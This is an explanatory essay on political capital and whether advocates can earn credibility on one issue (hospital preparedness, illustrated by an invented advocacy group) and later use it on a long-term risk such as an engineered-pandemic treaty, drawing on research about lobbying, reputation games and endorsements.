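# Political capital and long-term risk: earning credibility on one issue to use it on another

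## What political capital is and what the indirect route claims

Political capital is the stock of trust, goodwill and influence that lets a person or group affect political decisions. Politicians and commentators talk about it as though it were money. A president earns it by winning an election, spends it on a hard vote, and may run out. Advocates outside government have it too, usually in smaller amounts. Some people who worry about humanity's long-term future propose to build it deliberately, by first winning trust on a policy issue where progress is possible and later using that standing to address the danger that worries them most. This strategy is the indirect route.

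Ready Wards, an invented example, is an advocacy group with six staff that works on hospital preparedness. It asks the health ministry for stockpiles of masks, spare beds and a yearly drill. The founders care about all of these, but they worry most about a pandemic from a pathogen that someone has engineered to spread and kill. They eventually hope to win an international treaty that would make such a pathogen much harder to build. They suspect that a minister would politely turn away six strangers asking for a treaty, so they start with hospitals, expecting that in ten years the ministry will know them as the people who were right about the masks. Hospital preparedness is their first issue, the one on which they earn standing. Engineered pandemics are their target issue, the long-term risk on which they hope to use that standing later.

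### Where the concept comes from

*Political Influence* (Banfield, 2003), a reissue of Banfield's 1961 study of Chicago, defines influence as the ability to get others to act, think or feel as one intends. Banfield described political capital as a "stock of influence". An American city divides authority among many offices and boards, so anyone who wants something large done has to acquire small pieces of it from many people. Banfield wrote that a politician who spends the stock carelessly will soon be "out of business".

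Two years later Banfield and James Q. Wilson described the mayor of Chicago as a broker who gathers power much as an estate agent buys parcels of land for a development. Much of what the broker buys is speculation, they wrote in a passage quoted by the New York Review of Books in December 1963, since "he does not know exactly how it will be used". Ready Wards also gathers influence for later use, but its founders know exactly what they want it for, while the officials who grant it may not.

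The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu emphasised the people who grant political capital. In *Forms of Capital* (1986), he wrote that capital of any kind is "accumulated labor", so it takes time to build. He treated political capital as a form of credit, in an account usually traced to his 1991 book *Language and Symbolic Power*. *Assessing the Authority of Political Office-Holders* (Bennister, 't Hart and Worthy, 2014) quotes his definition, which says that political capital rests on belief and recognition, and that people confer on a person the very powers they recognise in him. Ready Wards therefore cannot award itself political capital. The credit exists in the minds of officials, who can withdraw it without telling anyone. Bourdieu added that a politician keeps it only through "unceasing work", because he must avoid discredit as well as earn credit.

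Holding political capital differs from using it. Kjaer (2013), in *Local Political Leadership*, took up Banfield's neglected idea to study four Danish mayors and modelled their leadership as a circulation, in which a good mayor earns capital, invests it where it yields most, and earns again. Bennister and colleagues similarly distinguish being in office, which is about gathering and conserving capital, from leading, which means spending it while keeping enough to survive. For an advocate, spending means making a request that is burdensome for the listener to grant, or that could damage the advocate's own standing if it fails or proves wrong. Asking a minister to defy the finance ministry therefore spends capital in a way that asking for a ten-minute briefing hardly does.

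### Reputation and position

The most useful division of political capital comes from the economist López (2002), whose *The Legislator as Political Entrepreneur* separates American legislators' reputational capital from their representative capital. Reputational capital is a legislator's standing with voters and other unorganised interests. It includes his party label, voting record, name recognition and anything else that helps voters predict what he will do. He builds it by advertising and by holding consistent positions over the years. Representative capital is what makes him effective at shaping policy, such as committee seats, seniority, contacts and legislative skill. Party leaders hand out much of it, and the studies López reviews suggest that they reward loyalty on close votes.

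Gaining one kind often means losing some of the other. López's example is the congressional votes on term limits in 1995 and 1997. A senator whose constituents want term limits may vote against them, losing some reputation at home but keeping the seniority that helps her serve her constituents later. López treats such a vote as a risky investment, because the return comes years later and depends on what many other people do in the meantime. Professional politicians misjudge these returns. In July 1988 Congress voted almost unanimously for a large expansion of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Better-off pensioners, who had to pay for it through a surtax, protested, and Congress repealed the law by similar margins in November 1989.

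López also describes a success. In 1993 James Inhofe, a little-known congressman from Oklahoma, campaigned against a rule that kept secret which members had signed petitions to force a bill out of committee. He won, the story made national headlines, and he was elected to the Senate the following year. Inhofe earned standing on one issue and used it elsewhere, though he used it to gain higher office. This is also a single anecdote, from an election in which Republicans took both houses of Congress.

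Ready Wards has no votes to cast, so the distinction needs some adjustment. The group's reputational capital is mostly credibility, the part of political capital that consists in being believed, both about facts and about one's motives. Its audience is officials and members of parliament more than voters. Its representative capital would be a seat on the ministry's advisory panel, or contacts among the people who draft the health budget. It follows from López's account that representative capital belongs to particular policy areas, which matters a good deal for the indirect route. A legislator on the agriculture committee can do more for farmers than a colleague on armed services can. Similarly, a seat on a hospital panel may count for little in the foreign ministry, whose diplomats would negotiate a treaty. A reputation for honesty is less obviously tied to one subject.

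Richard French's 2011 article "Political capital" added to this by relating both kinds of capital to public opinion, to the rewards and penalties that come with policy, and to political judgement. Judgement is especially relevant to Ready Wards, because the same standing is more useful to a group that knows when to use it.

### What political capital is not

Political capital is most easily confused with money. Joignant (2024), in *¿Qué es el capital político?*, classes money as an asset that can have political effects almost at once, not as capital. A donor could double Ready Wards' budget tomorrow, but the minister's trust in the group would take longer to build.

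Access is the chance to speak. A lobbyist who gets a meeting every month but never changes a decision has plenty of access and very little political capital.

Popularity is closer to political capital, but approval ratings, which commentators often treat as political capital itself, miss much of what lets a leader act. Bennister and his co-authors therefore looked for a broader measure. Popularity is hardly relevant to an advocacy group that most voters have never heard of, since its political capital may depend on the opinion of thirty people.

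Political will is the readiness of decision-makers, rather than advocates, to act on an issue and accept the consequences. Ready Wards could have the health minister's complete trust and still find her unwilling to fight over a treaty. Conversely, after a frightening outbreak, officials may become willing to act within days and may listen even to groups with no standing.

### Whether the concept explains anything

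Scholars have complained for years that the term "political capital" is used loosely. Bennister and Worthy (2012), in *'One is, after all, finite'*, called it an under-theorised shorthand, which some writers use for a leader's personal skills and others for the wider setting, especially the link between leader and public. *Political Capital Conceptualization* (2011), a content analysis of 750 publications from 1890 to 2008, found that the conceptual difficulties had persisted as the term spread. Joignant notes that even Bourdieu never felt the need to define it.

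The journalist Michael Hirsh went further in a February 2013 *National Journal* article, "There's No Such Thing as Political Capital", arguing that people often misunderstand the concept and that it is little help in explaining how political power works. The concept can mislead when commentators conclude that a president had capital because he won a hard vote, then that he had run out because he lost the next one. If the results are the only evidence of how much capital he had, his capital can't explain them.

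Joignant argues that the problem is hard to fix because politics, unlike an economy, has no prices. Polls are a little like prices, but they do not settle what a politician is worth, and an "exchange rate" between one kind of capital and another would require a unit that does not exist. An asset's value also changes with the state of politics. The expert credentials that served Mario Draghi in Italy, for example, would not be worth the same in every period. One of Joignant's examples bears directly on the indirect route. In 2019 President Sebastián Piñera of Chile won an international award for his climate policies, and a Chilean newspaper asked whether the political capital he was building up abroad would help him pass policies at home. Joignant replies that we do not know, because we know so little about what that capital consisted of.

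Bennister and colleagues tried to measure political capital with an index that scores a party leader from one to five on each of ten indicators of skills, relations and reputation. Some indicators are figures that anyone can look up, such as time in office or the change in the party's poll rating since the last election. Others, such as communicative performance, need a panel of experts to agree on a judgement. Users may weight the three groups as they like, so two careful analysts could reach different totals for the same leader. Three years later, in *Conclusions*, Bennister, 't Hart and Worthy (2017) still listed weighting as an open question. The index is also built for party leaders, so it does not suit Ready Wards, which has no party to poll and no leadership election to win.

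So Hirsh's objection holds against totals. Nobody can say that Ready Wards has forty units of capital and that a treaty requires sixty. But researchers can test more modest causal claims without waiting to see whether the treaty passes. They can test whether an official who has found a group reliable gives its next claim more weight than the same claim from a stranger, whether this effect shrinks when the subject changes, and whether it fades after two years or when the official moves to another post. The results could count against the indirect route. "Political capital" is then a convenient name for a family of such effects, without the parts of the metaphor that need a unit, which are the balance and the exchange rate.

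### Why anyone would want the indirect route

Interest in using the route against long-term risks comes largely from two overlapping groups. One is longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, chiefly because many more people may live in the future than now. The *Longtermist institutional reform report* from Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, refers to trillions of future lives and points out that an annual extinction risk of only 0.1% would give humanity a less than 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. A long-term risk, in this sense, is a risk of human extinction or of lasting damage to humanity's prospects, for example from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or uncontrolled artificial intelligence.

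Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to find where their time and money will do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, though many are not. Effective altruists compare projects with one another, so anyone who proposes spending years on hospital stockpiles for the sake of a treaty has to justify that choice against what else could be done in those years.

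Founders Pledge also explains why a longtermist might expect little interest from a ministry. Elected officials face voters every few years, so they favour policies with early, visible results they can take credit for, and people who are not yet born cannot vote. Founders Pledge therefore proposes working backwards from a long-term vision to intermediate objectives, and then to short-term ones that are achievable soon and likely to lead to the rest. Ready Wards also works backwards, but with a looser link between the stages. The short-term objectives that Founders Pledge lists, such as spreading knowledge of the risks credibly among policymakers, are already about the long term. The first issue on the indirect route need not be about the long term, as long as it gives the group standing it can use later.

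### The argument in five premises

Advocates usually argue for the indirect route informally, saying it is common sense to get known before asking for favours. The argument supports the conclusion that Ready Wards should start with hospitals for the sake of the treaty only if all of the following are true.

1. An advocate can earn credibility on the first issue. This premise depends on Bourdieu's idea of credit that others grant: good work on masks is not enough unless officials notice it and put it down to the group.
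2. Enough of that credibility transfers to the target issue. Transfer is the share of standing earned on the first issue that still counts on the target issue, where "share" can only mean more or less. López's distinction matters most here, since reputation and position may not travel equally well.
3. The credibility lasts until the advocate needs it. The premise relies on the picture of a stock that someone can save, as Banfield's politician does. It also relies on timing, because the chance to use the stock may come only in a policy window, a limited period in which a decision is open to influence.
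4. First wins help the later goal, or at least do not block it. This one is about political will more than political capital. Parliament might fund the stockpiles and conclude that it has dealt with pandemics, in which case the appetite for a treaty falls just as trust in Ready Wards reaches its peak.
5. The plan does better than the direct approach, which is to state the long-term concern to policymakers from the first meeting, once the advocate has counted the costs of exposure and drift. Exposure means that officials learn of the treaty plan from somebody else and feel misled, which strikes at the half of credibility that concerns motives. Drift means that the group slowly turns into a hospital lobby and stops wanting the treaty.

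The plan works as intended only if the first four premises all hold, which can be unlikely even when each is likely on its own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 70% chance of being true and that the chances are independent. All four then hold about 24% of the time. Assuming independence is probably too harsh, since a skilful group would tend to do well on several at once, and each premise can also hold in part. But even the right figure would not settle whether to begin with hospitals, because that also depends on the chance of getting the treaty by asking outright. A 24% chance is better than one in ten but worse than one in three.

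Better-prepared hospitals would save lives in an ordinary influenza season whether or not anyone signs a treaty. That is a reason to do the work, and for some members of Ready Wards it may be enough. But it does not support any of the five premises, so a founder who cites it when someone questions the treaty plan has not answered the question.

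## How advocates earn credibility with policymakers

An official who meets Ready Wards for the first time has little reason to believe or doubt the group. The indirect route starts with giving the official a reason to believe it. Advocates can do useful work for a busy office, keep turning up, fit in with the people they want to influence, or give information that consistently proves correct. An official may value a group for any of these and still not know whether to trust its motives.

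### Doing useful work

Political scientists have usually explained lobbying either as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion. Neither easily explains the old observation that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explained it by treating lobbying as a gift of labour. They make five assumptions about members of the American Congress and their lobbyists. A legislator has to work at a policy to influence it. Her time and staff are limited. She cares about several policies, and about some more than others. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they can quickly tell her things her office would need hours to find out.

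A lobbyist can therefore increase what a legislator gets done without changing what she wants. Hall and Deardorff draw this as a budget line, where the two goods are progress on the lobbyist's issue and progress on everything else. Suppose Ready Wards writes a speech on hospital beds that a member of parliament had already decided to give. This is a simple grant, which saves her a day that she may well spend mostly on railways. Most lobbying, they argue, is more like a matching grant, which the legislator can use only by putting in effort of her own. If Ready Wards drafts an amendment on mask stockpiles, the member has to take an assistant off other work and find colleagues to support it, so the offer draws her further into the group's issue.

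The theory is encouraging for a group of six people with no voters behind it. Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will give access to like-minded public interest groups that can't help them get re-elected, and they note that think tanks such as the Cato Institute already get it. But the theory also implies that a legislator owes the group nothing afterwards, because she is pursuing her own aims. Lobbyists also have little reason to help legislators whose views are uncertain, because the help may be wasted. So Ready Wards would work mostly for members who already care about hospitals, and its reputation would grow mainly among them.

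Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested the theory on American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. If lobbying adds to a legislator's capacity, an industry should benefit when its neighbours lobby her, even if it lobbies little itself. They measured how much each manufacturing industry shared its districts with large industries that had a lot to gain from lobbying. When this measure was two standard deviations higher, tariffs were higher by 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. They also looked at bills that each remove the tariff on a single narrow product. Legislators whose local industries wanted many such bills also sponsored more of them for other industries.

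This is good evidence that lobbyists add to what an office can do. It is hardly evidence about trust, because Serlin and You did not measure trust and the neighbouring industries gained without earning anyone's confidence. Ready Wards may similarly make an office more effective, and the office may then use its extra influence to help dairy farmers.

### Turning up

The Center for AI Policy was an American advocacy group that pressed Congress for strict laws on advanced AI and closed in 2025 after about two years. Its executive director estimated that the average congressional staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Large companies can hire former staff members who already know the offices, but the Center believed that a small group has to earn a hearing through persistence and credibility. It counted 406 meetings with congressional staff, held eight briefings on subjects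 including education, the workforce and cybersecurity, and ran informal happy hours where staff could meet researchers. The Center was open about its worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it is an example of building relationships, but not of the full strategy of earning credibility on one issue to use it on another.

Offices accepted the Center's edits to three draft bills, and three sponsors of bills quoted its endorsement in their press releases. Staff evidently found the group useful. It is harder to tell whether repeated contact was the reason, since an office can accept a good edit from a stranger. The figures also come from the Center's own people, who wanted donors to give more to advocacy. They admitted that they did not really know how much the group had achieved, and described it as an organisation set up for future impact. It ran out of money before anyone could find out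 whether its relationships would matter at a critical moment. Such relationships can also be lost when the people involved change jobs.

### Fitting in before dissenting

In 1958 the social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people earn "idiosyncrasy credits" from a group by following its norms and contributing to its work. The group then tolerates some unusual behaviour from them until the credits run out. The idea appeals to Ready Wards, whose founders hope that after ten years of talking sensibly about hospital beds, policymakers will have one conversation with them about engineered pathogens, even if it seems strange.

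In 1960 Hollander published an experiment that placed a confederate in small groups of male engineering students who had to solve a problem over fifteen rounds. The confederate gave the right answer in most rounds and broke the group's procedural rules at different stages. His influence grew as the others saw that he was competent, but breaking the rules from the outset reduced it somewhat. Wahrman and Pugh repeated the experiment with some changes in 1972 and found the opposite effect of timing. A competent confederate who broke the rules early had more influence, though the others liked him less. In 1982 Bray and colleagues compared people who conformed first with people who dissented steadily from the start. Both could sway a majority, and conforming first had some advantage in groups of men.

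So the case for showing competence is stronger than the case for conforming first. But even the result on competence may not carry over easily to a ministry. Hollander's students learned the right answer after every round, while an official may wait years for an outbreak that shows whether the stockpile was large enough. Breaking a rule of procedure among students is also a much smaller step than asking a government to negotiate a treaty.

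### Being right repeatedly

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how someone decides whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Assurances do not help, because anyone can give them. The adviser can become credible only by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information or by performing useful services.

Later theorists often use a simple version of the game, which goes as follows.

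1. The adviser knows a fact that the listener needs, such as whether the country has enough masks.
2. He is either a friend, who wants her to decide correctly, or an enemy, who gains when she decides wrongly. She does not know which.
3. He makes a report, she decides how far to rely on it, and then she finds out whether it was true.
4. She revises her opinion of him, and they play again, sometimes with much more at stake.

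In this version of Sobel's model, friends always tell the truth, so a single false report exposes an enemy and ends his influence. Before lying, an enemy has to compare what he would gain now with what he could gain later if the decision maker still believed him. When the stakes are low, he gives up little by telling the truth and keeps his credibility for a better occasion. When they are high, he may do better to lie and, in Sobel's phrase, "cash in on his reputation". *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applied this to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend for as long as that improves his opportunities.

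A careful listener will expect this. If she thought every enemy would wait for the big decision, she would discount the report that mattered most, and enemies would gain less by waiting. In theory, some enemies therefore lie early, while she still trusts them. Real players seem less careful. Experimenters had volunteers play the game for twenty rounds, with the fifth round worth five times as much as any other. Some listeners faced a computer that always told the truth, and the rest faced a human sender who gained by misleading them. About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, which is more often than the theory predicts. Listeners relied too heavily on senders who had been truthful until then.

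An enemy in the simple game can cheat only once, but trust sometimes recovers. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy for a sender who can rebuild trust, borrowed from warehouse restocking rules. The sender admits low quality until trust rises to an upper threshold, deceives until it falls below a lower one, then returns to honesty. Between the thresholds the sender may be doing either, so an official could trust two groups equally while one was rebuilding its reputation and the other was using it up.

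### How much a good record proves

The following figures are an illustration, not data. A minister thinks there is a 50% chance that Ready Wards is a friend, meaning that it shares her interests. Friends always report truthfully. The group makes three reports about hospitals, and all three turn out to be true. How much more she should trust it depends on what a non-friend would have done. If a non-friend lies in each report with probability *q*, then after *n* true reports Bayes' rule gives

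probability of a friend = 1 / (1 + (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

| How often a non-friend would lie | After one true report | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 67% | 89% | over 99% |
| A fifth of the time | 56% | 66% | 90% |
| Never | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Good conduct on small matters is evidence of good motives only if someone with other aims would have behaved differently. Three accurate reports from an advocacy group are strong evidence that it is on a minister's side if a group with other aims would have lied half the time. But if such a group would have told the truth anyway, the minister can read accurate reports for ten years and learn nothing about whose side the group is on.

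A popular first issue can help advocates win goodwill, but it gives them little chance to prove they are trustworthy, because being honest about it requires no sacrifice. Almost everybody wants better-prepared hospitals, for example, so almost any group that wanted a ministry's goodwill would support them and take care to get its figures right.

What the minister can learn from a group's honesty also depends on which other aims she suspects it of having. Suppose she plans to replace the masks in storage after five years, and Ready Wards tells her they will last ten. A mask manufacturer would have been tempted to agree with her plan, so she can be fairly confident that Ready Wards is not a front for one. But a group that works on hospitals for the sake of a treaty has no reason to lie about masks, so its honesty doesn't help her distinguish it from a group that cares only about hospitals.

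A group can provide better evidence of its aims by doing things that someone with other aims would avoid. Ready Wards might report that a drill it had campaigned for was a waste of money, or correct an error in its own figures before anyone else noticed it. Salonen and Wiberg separate the number of signals a person receives from their quality, and one admission of this kind may be worth more than fifty accurate briefings. However, it may upset the official who fought for the drill's budget.

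The simple game overstates the conflict between the minister and the founders of Ready Wards. The founders want her hospitals to work, and they would probably say that the treaty serves her interests too. The reasoning still applies if their aims diverge from hers where the most is at stake, for instance if they would be tempted to exaggerate the danger of engineered pathogens to get the treaty.

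A more serious limitation is that the listener in the game always finds out whether each report was true, while officials often don't, especially about rare disasters. If no pandemic comes, nobody learns whether the group's estimate of the necessary stockpile was right. This favours hospitals as a first issue, since anyone can count spare beds and see how a yearly drill went. Results that officials can check soon give Ready Wards a chance to show that it knows the subject, even if officials learn little about its motives from them.

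### Competence and motives

An official will rely on an advocate's word only if she believes that he knows the answer and would tell her the truth. A mask company's chemist may know more about filters than anyone in the ministry, but the minister would still want someone else to check his figures because his employer sells masks. A volunteer with nothing to gain may be sincere but wrong. If a Ready Wards forecast fails because the data were poor, the minister should think less of the group's competence, but not necessarily of its motives. If she suspects that the group skewed the forecast to get a bigger budget for stockpiles, better data next time will not restore her trust. She can tell these cases apart more easily if the group published its method beforehand.

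Trying to look competent can make an advocate less honest. If Ready Wards finds something surprising, an official may take the surprise as a sign of bad analysis. The group is then tempted to tone the finding down or withhold it until the group's reputation is safer. If it does so, the official gets advice that matches what she already thought, from a group she considers sound.

Hall and Deardorff argue that judging a group's motives is seldom difficult. Most groups take public positions in testimony, reports and press releases, so legislators know what the groups want, and lying can ruin a lobbyist. This argument is reasonable for a trade association with one well-known aim. It applies only partly to Ready Wards, which has a public record on hospitals but has not made its plan for a treaty public.

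Advocates who are open about their aims have a harder time persuading politicians, as *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (Li, 2024) shows with a model of a politician and a biased lobbyist. The lobbyist always wants the same decision. He designs an investigation in advance and cannot hide its result. An able politician already knows the right decision, while a less able one depends on the lobbyist, and the public tries to work out which kind it has. If the public knows what the lobbyist wants, a politician who goes against him looks more able. Agreeing with him therefore slightly hurts her reputation, so he needs better evidence to persuade her. If the public does not know his aim, her concern for her reputation may let him persuade her with weaker evidence.

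As an invented example, suppose a minister who depends on Ready Wards thinks there is a 30% chance that the stockpile needs doubling, and the group's investigation always recommends doubling when it is needed. If she will act once she is 50% sure, the group can design the investigation to also recommend doubling in up to 43% of the cases where it is unnecessary. If concern for her reputation makes her insist on being 60% sure, the limit falls to 29%.

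In Li's model, the politician knows what the lobbyist wants but the public may not, so the model does not cover officials who are unaware of the aim. It does explain why an advocate might prefer to keep his aims from the public, and why the public should want them disclosed. Li cites the lobby register that the European Parliament adopted in 2019, which requires lobbyists to state their policy preferences. A group with weak evidence would rather avoid the higher standard that comes with disclosure, so choosing to disclose is some evidence of good motives, even on an issue as popular as hospitals.

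## Whether credibility on one issue carries over to another

Suppose Ready Wards does well for three years, and the health ministry comes to rely on its figures for beds and masks. The second premise of the indirect route is that enough of this trust remains when the group starts talking about a treaty on engineered pathogens. The amount needed depends on how much trust the group could have earned by talking about the treaty from the start.

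### The break-even share

Let *t* be the transfer share. It is 0 if nothing earned on the first issue counts on the target issue, and 1 if all of it does. Suppose that standing grows at a yearly rate *a* on the first issue and *b* on the target issue, and that the group works for *n* years before it asks for the treaty. From a starting stock of 1, the direct approach yields (1 + *b*)ⁿ. The indirect route yields (1 + *a*)ⁿ, but only the share *t* of that is any use for the treaty. So the indirect route does better only if

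*t* > ((1 + *b*) / (1 + *a*))ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, standing grows by 40% a year on hospitals, where almost everyone welcomes the group, and by 15% a year on the treaty.

| Years of work | Standing from hospitals | Standing from the treaty | Break-even *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 1.52 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 2.01 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 28.93 | 4.05 | 0.14 |

Judged after three years, the founders' decision to start with hospitals was right only if more than about 55% of their standing carries over. If the direct approach would have earned them nothing, the threshold falls to about 36%.

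The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of a long wait. Ready Wards deals with perhaps thirty officials, and once they all trust it there is little left to earn. The transfer share may also shrink over ten years as officials come to associate the group mainly with hospitals. However, the formula slightly understates the value of waiting in one respect, because it discounts the standing the group had at the outset as well as what it earned later. If the original standing kept its full value on either issue, the three-year threshold would be about 0.30.

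Although *t* can't be measured precisely, the formula shows that an advocate of the indirect route has to argue that enough credibility carries over, not just some. The smaller the advantage of the easier issue, the larger the share that must carry over. A single number also leaves out two complications. Different listeners may carry over different amounts, and raising the target issue may reduce the credibility the group earned on the first, which a share between 0 and 1 cannot represent.

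### Lobbyists who follow legislators to new subjects

American lobbying records offer the best evidence that a relationship can continue after the issue changes. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) collected records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists who worked between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had donated to her campaign, and the median donation was $500. They argue that these donations mostly reflect existing ties, and they found no sign that lobbyists gave more to politicians who gained a powerful post.

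Bertrand and colleagues' main test uses the fact that members of Congress change committees. Suppose a congresswoman moves from health to defence. A lobbyist who sells his knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one who sells his relationship with her should take up defence. For every pair of lobbyist and moving politician, they counted the politician's new issues that were also new to the lobbyist. The average was 0.16, and it was between 17% and 77% higher if the lobbyist had given to the politician's campaign before the move. The high figures come from comparisons that ignore lasting differences between lobbyists, such as how many issues they work on. In comparisons that account for these differences, the increase was between about 17% and 35%.

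Lobbyists behave as though their standing with a politician helps them on subjects they have never worked on. Clients seem to agree, since they paid 8% to 10% more for a piece of lobbying when someone on the team was connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, but only 3% to 5% more when someone on the team specialised in it. When an issue became busy in Congress, the specialists did not earn more, and most of the extra work went to generalists who moved in. The Republican congressman John Boehner, whom Bertrand and colleagues quote, gave a reason when he said that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were complete mysteries to them, and that only long personal relationships let members tell the honest ones from the rest.

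The effect depends heavily on the listener. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists followed politicians of their own party but not those of the other party, and that generalists followed more than specialists did. Expertise seems to matter more for reaching politicians of the other party. About 17% of the generalists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among connected specialists.

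The study is limited evidence for Ready Wards, for two reasons. First, it measures which issues lobbyists work on, not whether politicians listen to them, so a lobbyist who follows a congresswoman to defence could be counted even if she ignores him. Second, the lobbyists in the study change subject when a politician they know gains authority over a new one, whereas Ready Wards would be changing subject while the health minister stays in her post, with no more power over treaties than before. The closest equivalent would be for her to become foreign minister and stay in touch with the group. Otherwise, her trust is useful mainly for an introduction to the colleague who handles treaties, who will have to make up his own mind.

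A relationship with one person can carry over from issue to issue, but it can lose its value when that person leaves. Bertrand and colleagues cite work by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, who found that former Senate aides who became lobbyists lost revenue when the senator they had worked for left office.

### A scientific journal endorses a candidate

In 2020 *Nature*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. If the journal's scientific standing carried over to electoral politics, the endorsement should have improved some readers' opinion of Biden. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested this with an online experiment on 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement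 with a screenshot of it, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the 3,885 participants who favoured Biden or Trump.

*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden had no clear effect on how either candidate's supporters rated Biden's or Trump's competence on the pandemic or on science, the subjects it dealt with. But it greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*. Their rating of how well informed the journal is fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their rating of its impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters rated the journal 0.11 standard deviations better informed, but no more impartial.

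Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading and Americans were searching for news of it, Zhang offered all participants free articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. In the comparison group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s article. The figure was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement therefore lost *Nature* readers on science, its area of expertise, while changing hardly anyone's mind about politics.

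*Nature*'s endorsement may also have reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general, which fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, reran the analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for a loss of trust in scientists generally. Zhang also showed participants a statement from the journal about the scientific consensus on climate change, and the endorsement made no measurable difference to whether they believed it. Distrust may stay within a subject, or most Americans may have made up their minds about climate change long before.

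Zhang measured the endorsement's effect on people who had just read about it and did not follow them up to see whether it lasted. An endorsement is also an extreme request, because a journal that tells people how to vote takes a side against half its audience. Trump supporters who had not thought *Nature* would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were sure it had. Asking for a policy may be much safer. Zhang contrasts the result with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who advocated climate policies lost little or no credibility. Ready Wards is asking for a policy, a treaty on pathogens, so its position is closer to that of Kotcher's scientists than to that of *Nature*, at least until one party adopts the treaty and the other starts to campaign against it.

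### A president and four statesmen

Two days after he won re-election in November 2004, George W. Bush told reporters that he had earned "political capital, and now I intend to spend it". He had campaigned mainly on terrorism and the war in Iraq. For much of the following year, he promoted a plan to let younger workers put part of their Social Security taxes, which pay for public pensions, into personal investment accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress and he toured the country to argue for the plan, but neither house voted on it.

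Bush's pension plan might have failed under any president, so its failure is weaker evidence than it looks that standing earned on security did not help on pensions. Older Americans vote in large numbers and tend to punish anyone who seems to threaten their pensions. People also expected the plan from Bush, who had favoured personal accounts since before he became president, so a doubtful voter learned very little about the pension system from hearing him say it needed them.

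In January 2007, four men who had helped to run or defend the American nuclear arsenal called on the United States to lead an effort to abolish nuclear weapons. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents, William Perry had been secretary of defense under a Democrat, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), they argued that deterrence was becoming more dangerous and less effective as more states, and perhaps terrorists, acquired the bomb. They also listed steps towards abolition, including cutting nuclear forces in every country that has them, removing short-range weapons, and ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

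Peace groups had said much of this for years. The Global Security Institute's *GSI eNewsletter* (2007) told supporters that the four had endorsed everything its panel of security experts had been working for. Krieger (2007), a disarmament advocate, wrote in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world* that the article was amazing less for the proposal than for the people making it. Politics rarely comes closer to an experiment that changes the messenger and keeps the message the same.

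### Why an unlikely messenger can be believed

Economists have modelled this effect using the example of Richard Nixon, who built his career on fierce anti-communism and then opened relations with communist China. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) start from the fact that a leader usually knows more than voters about whether a policy will work, and that voters don't know exactly what he wants. Voters therefore have to guess how much of a proposal is due to the circumstances and how much to his own leanings.

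A simplified version of their model shows how the guess works. Let *x* be how conciliatory a proposal is. It is the sum of three things, which are the leader's usual position *c*, pressures within his party that voters can't see, and the circumstances γ, which only he observes. If circumstances call for more conciliation, γ is higher, and everyone would want a more conciliatory policy if they knew. A voter who sees only *x* and knows *c* will estimate γ as

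*w*(*x* − *c*)

where *w* is the part of the unexplained variation in proposals that comes from circumstances and not from party pressures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *w* is one half, current policy is at 0, and the typical voter would keep it there in normal circumstances. A leader proposes an opening to China at 3. If he is a hawk whose usual position is −2, the voter estimates γ at 2.5 and thinks the best policy is 2.5. She supports the proposal because it is much closer to 2.5 than current policy is. If the leader is a dove whose usual position is 2, she estimates γ at only 0.5. The same proposal then looks far too conciliatory to her, and she prefers current policy.

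In the full model, the leader also adjusts his proposal with the next election in mind. Cukierman and Tommasi find that moderate right-wing policies are more likely to come from right-wing parties and extreme ones from left-wing parties, with the reverse for left-wing policies. The effect is therefore strongest for large and rare changes. It occurs only when the leader needs public approval and voters must decide before they can see the results. Cukierman and Tommasi's examples include the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt after ten years of opposing exchanges of land for peace. They add that reform does not always need an unlikely leader, since Margaret Thatcher privatised industries as her supporters expected.

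In the model, credibility depends on the combination of politician and policy, so the same hawk can be more believable than a dove when arguing for peace and less believable when arguing for a new missile. Ready Wards therefore can't work out its transfer share, or how well its standing carries over, just by asking how much the ministry trusts it.

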